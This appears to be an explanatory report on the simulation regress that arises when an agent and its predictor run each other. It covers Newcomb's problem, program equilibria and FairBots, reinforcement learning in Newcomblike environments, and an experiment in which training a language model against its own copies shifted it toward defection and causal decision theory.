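# Predicting an agent by simulating it when the agent simulates its predictor

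## Why two programs that simulate each other never finish

Running a copy of a computer program is the most direct way to find out what it will do. The copy receives the same input and performs the same steps, so its output can serve as the forecast. This method requires no theory of the program, and it works on a large neural network as well as on ten lines of Python. It fails when the program decides what to do by running its own forecaster, because the forecaster then runs the program, which runs the forecaster again, without end. This problem, called the simulation regress, is best known from game theory, where researchers study programs that can read each other's source code, but it can arise wherever an agent's surroundings contain a forecast of that agent.

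A *policy* is the function that turns what an agent observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. In current AI systems it is usually a trained neural network. A *predictor* is the part of the environment that forecasts the agent's action and sets the payoff based on that forecast. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from a given starting situation. To simulate the agent, a predictor performs a rollout of the agent's policy and reads off the action.

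### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a payoff that depends on a forecast is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Neal (2026) describes it this way in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A participant faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The participant may take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). Earlier, a predictor examined the participant and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents afterwards.

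One-boxers point out that people who take one box mostly leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both mostly leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theory supports one-boxing because it rates an action by what one should expect on learning that one had taken it. Two-boxers reply that the $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. Causal decision theory supports two-boxing because it counts only what an action brings about.

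The two theories can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability R whichever choice the participant makes, one-boxing has an expected value of R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. The first is larger when R exceeds 0.5005. Neal argues that a predictor could reach useful accuracy with human participants through statistical patterns alone, using an examination and some personal history. Such a predictor runs no copy of anyone, so it avoids the regress. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy, however, would require simulating the participant's thoughts. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) similarly argues that a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of the person.

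Such a copy is routine for software, though it is science fiction for people. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest viewing a language model as a program whose architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings determine its output. Anyone who has all of these can run the model again.

### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

The other game in this report is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, describes in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each of two players either takes 1 for itself (defects) or gives the other player 3 (cooperates). In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

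| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way score 1 each, though both could have scored 3.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs an action. The submitted programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player gains by replacing only their own. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term and showed that cooperation is possible in such an equilibrium even when the players meet only once. It uses a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason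 to switch. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts that others had found the same program in the 1980s.

The exact-copy program cooperates only with an identical program, so one extra space in either file makes it defect. The comparison also fails if one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, else defect" and the other writes the equivalent "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Both programmers want to cooperate, but their programs defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 3. The players could agree on a text beforehand, but Oesterheld doubts that this helps when people write complicated programs independently and at different times. A list of approved texts would let the program cooperate with a few more programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody must then do all the reasoning about whom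 to trust in advance, outside the program.

The natural remedy is to simulate the other program and judge it by what it does rather than how it is written. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs that simulate their opponents treat any two opponents alike if they act alike. But Filan points out in the interview that the two reordered exact-copy programs do not act alike, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. Judging by behaviour would therefore not make those two programs cooperate with each other, though it gives programmers a reason to write something else.

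### Two FairBots

The obvious something else is a program that runs its opponent and does the same in return. A program that cooperates if it finds that its opponent cooperates with it goes by the name FairBot, and the naive version takes three lines:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if opponent(FairBot) = cooperate: return cooperate
    return defect
```

This works well against simple opponents. If the opponent always cooperates, FairBot runs it, finds that it cooperates, and cooperates too, so each side gets 3. If the opponent always defects, FairBot also defects, and each side gets 1. So anyone writing a program to play against FairBot does better if the program cooperates.

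Suppose both players submit this program. We call the two copies A and B, and write A(B) for a run of A with B as its opponent.

1. The game starts A(B). The second line of A requires the value of B(A), so A starts B(A).
2. The second line of B requires the value of A(B), so B starts A(B).
3. This new run of A has the same code and the same input as the run in step 1. It starts B(A), and so on.

No run in this chain ever reaches a `return`. Suppose A(B) finished after *a* steps and B(A) after *b* steps. A(B) contains a complete run of B(A) and at least one step of its own, so *a* ≥ *b* + 1. By the same reasoning, *b* ≥ *a* + 1. Together these give *a* ≥ *a* + 2, which no finite number satisfies. On a real computer, each unfinished call also takes up memory, and the process crashes when the memory runs out.

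Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The simulating predictor is a kind of FairBot, because it runs the agent and puts the million in the box if the agent one-boxes. If the agent also runs the predictor to learn what the box contains, each keeps simulating the other and neither finishes. Such an agent also breaks a rule of the original problem, because Neal's conditions allow participants to know how the predictor works but not what it predicted.

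Theorists have handled programs that never answer by convention. Tennenholtz used a language without loops, in which every program halts. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows either a guarantee that programs halt or a rule that treats endless running as a default action such as defection. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoff undefined. Filan recalls a tournament on the forecasting site Manifold that disqualified any program that ran too long. If the default is defection, two naive FairBots get 1 each, the same as they would have got without seeing any source code, so the convention sets their payoffs without helping them cooperate.

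### What the regress requires

The regress occurs only if each program runs the other in full. If A runs B and B merely returns an action, both programs finish. A program can also read its opponent's source code without starting a regress. The exact-copy program examines every character of its opponent and always halts, because comparing two files does not execute either of them. Programs that search for a proof about the opponent, up to some maximum length, halt for the same reason.

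The simulations go on forever only if the inner run also asks for the same result as the outer one, or at least leads back to it. Take a program that cooperates if its opponent cooperates *with a program that always cooperates*. When two such programs, A and B, meet, A simulates B against an unconditional cooperator. The simulated B then runs that cooperator against a copy of itself, which returns "cooperate", so both programs finish. But A's simulation shows how B plays against a different program, not how B plays against A. An opponent that cooperates with unconditional cooperators and defects against every other program would get 4 and leave A with 0.

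Finally, the chain of simulations continues forever only if nothing interrupts it. It would end if the programs limited the number of nested simulations, had a small chance at each call of answering without simulating, or reused a stored answer from an earlier run.

Most policies do not meet these requirements. A policy that only reacts to observations cannot cause the regress. For example, one pass through an ordinary feed-forward network is a fixed number of arithmetic operations, none of which starts the predictor, so the predictor runs the policy, gets an action and fills the box.

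A policy that plans can enter an infinite regress, but it doesn't always. To compare one-boxing with two-boxing, a planner runs a model of its environment forward under each choice. If that model contains a working copy of the predictor, and the predictor runs the planner, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. A coarser model, such as "the predictor is right 99 times in 100", includes no predictor to run, so the regress doesn't arise.

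A policy that can write and run code could start simulating its own predictor, deliberately or by accident, and language models have the skills to do this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models play program games by writing Python programs that read the opponent's code. They also tested whether models could tell, from source code alone, if a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. Across 239 strategies, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and class names replaced, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. The test covered reading programs, not simulating a predictor, but a model that can read programs this well and run code has almost all the abilities the regress requires.

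### Endless running and contradiction

The regress is easily confused with a different obstacle to prediction, an agent that does the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare predicting such an agent to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong, which means no map can be accurate, however good the mapmaker.

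The difference shows up if one sets simulation aside and asks which forecasts would come true once the agent has seen them. In Newcomb's problem:

| Agent's rule on seeing the forecast | Forecasts that come true | Agent's payoff if so |
|---|---|---|
| One-box regardless | one-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box regardless | two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Do as forecast | either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | none | – |

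Two naive FairBots belong in the third row. "Both cooperate" and "both defect" are each consistent with their code, but running the programs never produces either answer. One can look for a consistent answer directly, without simulating, but this requires a way to choose between the two. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a predictor can steer an agent of this sort by choosing which consistent forecast to announce.

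The contrary agent in the last row defeats even a predictor that halts at once. Suppose the predictor always forecasts one-boxing, without running anything. The agent sees the forecast, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. The forecast is wrong even though every program has finished, so a method for stopping the regress would not help. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such a predictor either is inaccurate or does not reveal its forecast. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) concludes more broadly that no algorithm can predict agents in general, because a program can falsify predictions about itself. The argument resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. It rules out a predictor that works on every agent, including agents able to run it. A predictor may still be right every time about an agent that cannot access its forecast.

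### Training incentives and planning incentives

If a simulation does finish and the predictor gets its forecast, the agent's gain from one-boxing or cooperating depends on what shapes its behaviour. The *training incentive* is the direction in which the reward signal changes the policy, whatever the agent understands. The *planning incentive* is what an agent gains by choosing one action over another when it knows the set-up and reasons about it.

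Reinforcement learning can lead a policy to earn less. Suppose a policy one-boxes 99 times in 100 and two-boxes otherwise, because its training includes some random exploration. The predictor forecasts the policy's usual action, so at first the opaque box is always full. One-boxing then earns $1,000,000, and the occasional two-boxing earns $1,001,000. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring action more frequent, so two-boxing spreads. Once two-boxing is the usual action, the predictor leaves the box empty. Two-boxing now earns $1,000 and one-boxing earns nothing, so the policy keeps two-boxing and ends up with $1,000 a round.

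An agent that understood the arrangement could see that always taking one box earns $1,000,000 a round while always taking both earns $1,000, and so keep taking one. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which an agent applies to be a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing once as a random experiment might benefit the agent, since the interviewer may be unable to foresee it, but an agent with a settled disposition to steal would not get the job.

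The strength of the planning incentive depends on how the agent reasons. A causal decision theorist would normally take both boxes, since they are already filled. Neal argues that this changes if the simulated participant is conscious and has the same experiences as the real one, because a participant deliberating in front of the boxes then cannot tell which of the two it is. It may be the simulation, whose choice decides whether the million goes into the box. On this reasoning, causal decision theory also recommends one-boxing.

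## Training environments that run a copy of the learner

In the simplest case, simulation goes in one direction only. The training environment runs a copy of the policy to forecast its action, while the policy merely reacts to what it observes. A round of Newcomb's problem then has four steps:

1. The environment copies the policy's current weights and shows the copy the two boxes.
2. The copy samples an action. If it one-boxes, the environment puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box.
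3. The real policy sees the same boxes and samples its own action.
4. The environment pays out the money as reward, and the training algorithm updates the policy.

Every step finishes because the policy never runs the environment. An environment could also forecast from recordings of an earlier policy, but these go out of date as the policy changes. Making a fresh copy each round keeps the forecast current, though which policy the training produces remains an open question.

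### Rewards that depend on the whole policy

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action taken. This assumption fails when the reward also depends on a forecast of the agent's action. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 if the policy usually one-boxes and $1,000 if it usually two-boxes, though the state and the action are the same.

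*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *Newcomblike decision process* for such cases. It is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, where S and A are finite sets of states and actions, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The function T(s, a, π) determines the next state, and R(s, a, s′, π) determines the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Both take the whole policy π as an input, unlike their counterparts in a Markov decision process. An optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted reward when the same π chooses the actions and is the input to T and R.

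The definition can be met without anyone running a copy. Bell and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that tries careful driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days those are, so they treat the car the same every day, and careful driving looks worthwhile because it reduces accidents. Once a whole fleet drives carefully and other drivers know it, they cut the cars off, and journeys take longer than they did in the experiment.

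Running a copy is the practical way to create this dependence in software. Bell and colleagues point out that an environment that has a program's source code may be unable to work out the program's exact action probabilities but can always estimate them by sampling. Their predictor therefore responds to the probability of one-boxing, not to the action itself. In the usual philosophical version, the predictor forecasts the action with some fixed accuracy and the participant cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version, because one-boxing pays more on average.

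### Who gets the credit for a full box

Suppose the policy one-boxes with probability *p*. The copy also one-boxes with probability *p*, but it draws its own random number. The opaque box is then full with probability *p*, whatever the real policy does. One-boxing earns *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more than that. The policy as a whole earns

*p* × 1,000,000*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1,000,000*p* + 1,000) = 1,000 + 999,000*p*.

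| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $10,990 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,010 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 ahead in every row, yet the policy earns more the less often it two-boxes.

Training can move the policy toward one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on whose action gets credit for the reward. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, makes each sampled action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. Let X be 1 if the real policy one-boxes and 0 otherwise, and define Y the same way for the copy. The reward is 1,000,000Y + 1,000(1 − X).

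An update that credits only the real action compares rounds where X = 1 with rounds where X = 0. The box is full equally often in both, so rounds with one-boxing average $1,000 less, and the update makes one-boxing less common. An update that credits the copy's action compares rounds where Y = 1 with rounds where Y = 0. Rounds where Y = 1 average $1,000,000 more, so this update makes one-boxing more common. The two differences, −$1,000 and $1,000,000, add up to $999,000, which is the rate at which the policy's average reward rises with *p*.

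The prisoner's dilemma against a copy works the same way. Each player gets 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the player itself defects, so a policy that cooperates with probability *p* averages 1 + 2*p*.

| Game | Credit for the real action | Credit for the copy's action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: one-boxing | −1,000 | +1,000,000 | +999,000 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperating | −1 | +3 | +2 |

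Standard training code credits only the real action, because the copy runs inside the environment and the algorithm treats everything there as outside the policy's control. To credit the copy's action too, a programmer would have to record it as one of the policy's own and assign it the same reward.

The training incentive to two-box is consistent but weak at these stakes. When *p* is 0.5, the copy's random choice changes the reward by $1,000,000, while the real action changes it by $1,000. A learner needs about half a million rounds of each action before the standard error of the difference falls to $1,000, so a short training run could drift towards either action by chance. The algorithm can remove this noise by filling the box once and comparing several real actions against it, since their rewards then differ only by the $1,000.

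The calculation also assumes that the copy and the real policy draw separate random numbers. If they share their randomness, they always act alike and training no longer favours the causal choice, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action. In the simplest form of Q-learning, for a problem with a single state, such a learner keeps an estimate Q(*a*) for each action *a*. After taking that action and receiving reward *r*, it replaces Q(*a*) with (1 − α)Q(*a*) + α*r*, where α is a small learning rate. It mostly takes the action with the highest Q and sometimes tries another.

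A policy π is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it might take is a best action given the forecast that π itself produces. Formally, any action *a* that π takes in state *s* with positive probability must maximise q<sub>π</sub>(*a* | *s*), the expected discounted reward from taking *a* in *s* while following π. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing fails this test because it guarantees a full box, and two-boxing with a full box would earn $1,001,000. Always two-boxing passes because one-boxing with an empty box would earn nothing, and it is the only policy that passes. Likewise, always defecting is the only strongly ratifiable policy in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

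Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner of this kind becomes greedy over time and its estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. This is because if the policy settled while another action was better, continued exploration would eventually raise that action's estimate above the rest, and the learner would switch. Common algorithms such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the accuracy condition if they try every action infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face rewards that change continuously with the policy. So in Newcomb's problem, a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on two-boxing, which earns $1,000 a round.

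A learner that stops exploring can settle on a wider range of policies. Its policy need only be *weakly ratifiable*, which means that all the actions it takes earn the same. Any policy that always takes one action satisfies this. Suppose a learner tries two-boxing once, finds the opaque box empty and gets $1,000. It then one-boxes, finds the box full, and never tries anything else. It will keep earning $1,000,000 because it still estimates that two-boxing pays $1,000 and never discovers that it now pays more than one-boxing.

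Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects the man to be. The reward is 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner can't do this because it almost always picks the city with the higher estimated reward. While it favours Damascus, Death usually goes there, and the estimate for Damascus falls until Aleppo looks better. Then the same thing happens in Aleppo. A softmax learner can mix between the cities because its probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with that action's estimate. In simulations of an asymmetric version, it reliably found the right mixture if its randomness declined slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also built a three-action problem in which softmax learners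 almost surely never converge, even though a strongly ratifiable policy exists.

### Environments that ask what the agent would have done

The theorems covered only learners that estimate action values and don't plan. Around the same time, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) ran several standard algorithms in environments that simulate them, in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. These algorithms included the policy-gradient methods that Bell and colleagues had left for later work.

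An ordinary environment is a function μ that takes the history x₁y₁…xₙyₙ, where each x is an observation with a reward and each y is an action, and returns the next observation and reward. An *extended environment* is a function μ(π, x₁y₁…xₙyₙ) that also takes the agent π, so it can run π on any history, including one that never happened. A Newcomblike decision process is roughly the special case in which the history on which μ runs π differs from the real one only in its latest observation.

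Replaying the agent's whole history at every step would be slow. The researchers' software instead gives the environment the agent's class, the code from which it can create a fresh, untrained copy. The environment makes one copy at the start and trains it a step at a time alongside the real agent. One of their environments rewards an agent for acting as it would if it had never received any reward. In simplified form:

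```
start:
    twin = new untrained agent

each step, given the real agent's action:
    if action = twin.act(observation): reward = +1
    otherwise: reward = -1
    twin.train(observation, action, reward 0)
    return reward
```

The real agent learns from rewards of +1 and −1, while its twin experiences the same history with every reward set to 0. The setup works only if two agents with identical training act identically, since otherwise the twin's choice is weak evidence of what the real agent will choose.

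Their Tempting Button game is closer to Newcomb's problem. A button appears on a quarter of turns. Pushing it gives a reward of +1, and not pushing it gives −1. On the other turns, the agent's action has no effect. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to see what it would do if there were a button, then gives −1 if the copy would push and +1 if it wouldn't. Always pushing averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 a turn, and never pushing averages +0.5.

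Alexander and colleagues ran four algorithms for 100,000 steps with five random seeds each. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, and A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods. If the copy pushes as often as the agent, an agent that pushes a fraction *b* of the time averages 0.5 − *b*, so the scores also show roughly how often each algorithm pushed.

| Agent | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
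|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |
| Never pushing | +0.5 | 0% |

All four did worse than an agent that decides by tossing a coin, which would average 0. They did worse because of how the algorithm assigns credit. When there is a button, pushing it raises the reward by 2, and the algorithm credits the push. The copy's tendency to push lowers the reward by 2 on three times as many turns, but the algorithm attributes those losses to whatever irrelevant action the real agent took at the time.

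Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent needs to reflect on its own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many such environments. Tempting Button alone doesn't require reflection, since a program that ignores buttons gets the top score. Their argument concerns average performance over a very wide range of environments, where no single fixed habit would succeed.

They also proposed a modification called the *reality check*. The modified agent first checks whether it would have taken every past action in the history it receives. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it treats the history as impossible and repeats its first action forever. The check is recursive, but it terminates because each call uses a shorter history. The modified agent behaves like the original in every history that occurs and differs only in simulated histories that could not occur.

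The reality check helps because it makes the environment simpler. In the game that rewards ignoring rewards, the twin's history eventually contains an action that the twin would not have taken. From then on the twin repeats one action, and the real agent only has to learn to copy it. Experiments combined CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with this game and with another that rewards acting as if one's learning rate were half as large. Over 10,000 episodes and ten repetitions, the reality check significantly improved DQN and PPO in both combinations.

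It would not help in Tempting Button or Newcomb's problem. The copy in Tempting Button sees the agent's real past with only the latest observation changed, so all the past actions pass the check. In Newcomb's problem the copy sees exactly what the real agent sees.

### A language model against its own copies

The algorithms in those experiments started with no knowledge of game theory. A language model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma and explain why two identical players might cooperate, so it might resist the training incentive. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) tested this on Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

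The model received 32 prompts, each describing a one-off game against another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. In one, two market stallholders each decide whether to hold their price or cut it. Cooperating usually reduced a player's payoff by 1 point and raised the other player's by 2. For each prompt the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15. The training method, a version of GRPO, then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

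With this scoring, a defecting answer never scores below the average. If 90% of answers cooperate, a cooperating answer earns about 0.8 points on average and a defecting answer about 1.8. At the first training step, Kimi's answer to the market prompt discussed slashing the price but kept it unchanged, on the reasoning that an identical copy would reach the same conclusion. Training converged on defection after 70 steps. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing, so the average reward fell during training.

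One reader called that a catastrophic failure of the algorithm. Others replied under the post that the algorithm was working as designed, because each update improves the policy against copies whose behaviour stays fixed. The copies then change too, which the update does not account for. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on whether the developer wants a policy that beats its current opponents or one that does well when everyone uses it.

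A developer who wants the second can change what earns credit. Suppose cooperating gives the other player 3 and takes 1 from the cooperator. If each player receives the pair's total payoff, the real action alone earns a credit of +2 for cooperating. This doesn't work in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has no payoff to share. Commenters raised another option, which is to vary the weights instead of the actions. Evolution strategies, for example, add random noise to a network's weights and favour the versions that score well. If the environment forecasts each version separately, those that one-box more often find more full boxes, so the comparison can favour one-boxing.

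The training also changed how Kimi reasoned outside these games. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 switched the other way. Seven of the 24 questions involved a predictor. The training incentive can therefore alter the reasoning an agent later uses to plan. The researchers acknowledge that the strength of the effect in commercial training remains unknown, because their prompts copied the textbook dilemma and real training tasks rarely do.

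### What an agent gains by reasoning about the copy

An agent that understands the four steps of the training round may still two-box. Under evidential decision theory, its choice depends on how precisely it knows its own *p*. If it knows *p* exactly, perhaps from tests on its weights, its next action is another random draw. That draw gives the agent no information about the copy, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

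Now suppose the agent considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. One-boxing is evidence that *p* is high and raises the expected value of *p* to 2/3, while two-boxing lowers it to 1/3. The agent therefore expects $666,667 from one-boxing and $334,333 from two-boxing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same beliefs give a tie, with 2 points for either action. According to a footnote to the post, they favour defection with the smaller benefit in the Kimi experiment.

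Causal decision theory can reach one-boxing through Neal's argument that the agent can't tell whether it is the copy or the real participant. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the calculation for an agent that thinks each possibility equally likely. One-boxing causes a gain of $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy and a loss of $1,000 if it is the real participant, so on average it is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. The gain and loss are the two credits from the training calculation, each weighted by a half, so the agent's reasoning gives the same answer as an update that credits both actions would.

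The stakes are so uneven that a credence of just over 1 in 1,001 in being the copy is enough to justify one-boxing. But the argument works only if the copy cares about the money that the real agent receives, because a copy that cared only about itself would have no reason to one-box.

When the predictor is imperfect, it is disputed how likely the agent should think it is to be the simulated copy. Cooper and colleagues model a 75% accurate predictor as one that tosses a coin, then either runs the agent or fills the box at random. The agent might put its chance of being the copy at 1/4, because half of the possible worlds contain a copy and half of the runs in such a world are simulated. Or it could say 1/3, because on average one run in three is a simulation. One-boxing is the better choice in this problem under either credence. For more general problems, they show that if the environment's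 response changes smoothly with the policy, causal decision theory with suitable beliefs of the second kind permits the policy that is best in advance. If the response jumps, no reasonable beliefs achieve this in some problems.

An agent can also avoid these questions about evidence and identity by comparing whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. The implementation computes the value of each policy in a list of candidates, including randomised ones, and samples an action from the best.

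In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor, whose accuracy α is between 0.5 and 1, reads the agent's one-boxing probability *p* directly, without running a copy, and forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A perfect predictor therefore forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*, as a copy would. Raising *p* changes the average reward at a rate of 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α exceeds 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy, two-boxed below it, and earned the best available reward throughout. With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005, as before.

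The agent also played optimally in Death in Damascus, including the asymmetric version that calls for an uneven mixture. However, it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Any planner that compared average rewards across values of *p* would have made the same choices in Newcomb's problem, with or without infra-Bayesianism. The experiment where the agent did learn had no predictor. In it, the agent chose between two slot machines, one of which might occasionally cause a huge loss.

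*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes a hypothesis in which each round begins with an unknown forecast, and any action that contradicts the forecast leads to an impossible outcome. Impossible outcomes don't count towards the worst case. That leaves one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one, so a learner that includes this hypothesis must learn to one-box to keep its losses low relative to the best policy. But the hypothesis assumes a perfect predictor. If the copy draws its own random numbers, a learner that randomizes between one-boxing and two-boxing will occasionally take both boxes and find the million there.

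### Once the learner can model its environment

Aryal and colleagues' agent could plan without a regress because it had a formula for how the forecast depends on *p*. A learner that builds its own model may not have one. It might record only that the box has been full in 99 rounds out of 100. Planning with that model finishes quickly, but the model treats the 99% as fixed, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better and the planner makes the same mistake as the value-based learners.

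To see the advantage of one-boxing, the planner's model must show that the box's contents depend on the policy. The most faithful model is the environment's own code, including the step that runs a copy. Alexander and colleagues describe their environments as a mirror image of agents that simulate the environment, such as programs that use Monte Carlo tree search to play out possible moves before choosing one. A planner with this model combines the two:

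```
policy(boxes):
    a = environment(one-box)
    b = environment(two-box)
    return the action with the higher payout

environment(action):
    forecast = policy(boxes)
    return payout(action, forecast)
```

The two functions call each other endlessly, as the two FairBots did. The definition of an extended environment assumes that the agent returns an action for every history. This agent never returns one, so the environment can't return a reward. Training stops partway through a round, before the policy has obtained the value of one-boxing or considered two-boxing.

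## When one side can simulate the other but not the reverse

An agent and its predictor call each other endlessly only if both have time to run each other in full. If the predictor has much less computing time than the agent, it needs a method that takes less computation, such as reading the agent's code and reasoning about it. The agent can still run the predictor to the end and learn what the opaque box contains. Both programs finish, but the agent earns less than a much simpler program would.

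### Agent simulates predictor

The AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed this version of Newcomb's problem in April 2010, distilling it from prisoner's dilemma examples that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Vladimir Slepnev posted it on the forum LessWrong in May 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". A round goes like this:

1. The predictor reads the agent's source code. It has no time to run the code, but it can see that the agent will work out the forecast, treat it as settled and take whichever action pays more.
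2. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The predictor therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
3. The agent runs the predictor and learns that the box is empty.
4. One-boxing would now pay nothing and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

The forecast is correct, and the agent gets $1,000. A one-line program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can read the program and see what it will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weak FairBot reasoning about a stronger opponent of this kind expects it to defect, so the FairBot defects too. Each side then gets 1 instead of 3.

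The agent loses because of how it uses the forecast. If it ran the predictor and then took one box whatever the forecast, the box would be full, provided the predictor could tell this from the agent's code. The agent must be willing to take one box even after learning that it is empty, though an accurate predictor would never leave it empty for such an agent. An agent that never runs the predictor is easier to predict.

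Training doesn't correct the mistake. Even if a policy observes the forecast, reward favours two-boxing because it earns $1,000 more under either forecast. An agent that plans by taking the forecast as given has the same $1,000 incentive to two-box. Neal's argument for one-boxing, that the agent might be the simulated copy, no longer applies because this predictor never runs a copy.

### More time against stronger axioms

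*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal model by Slepnev in which both sides search for proofs. The model uses two sets of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) describes the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger and can prove that whatever PA proves is true.

The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

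| Side with more time | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | ZFC proofs up to a length N | all PA proofs | $1,000,000 |
| Agent | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a length N | $1,000 |

When the predictor has more time, the agent can't simulate the predictor's proof search to the end. But the agent can prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes, because PA proves only true statements and can check any finished run of the agent. So the agent proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, finds no proof of a better outcome, and one-boxes.

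When the agent has more time than the predictor, it can trace the predictor's whole search. If the search ends with a full box, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If it ends with an empty box, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent two-boxes in both cases, and the predictor has a short proof of that, so it leaves the box empty.

The two cases also differ in who trusts whom. A commenter on the post notes that the agent in the losing case cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are even consistent. Two-boxing is arguably right for an agent with no reason to believe the forecast. The result therefore depends on the agent's weaker axioms as well as its extra time.

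### Scriven's unpredictable chooser

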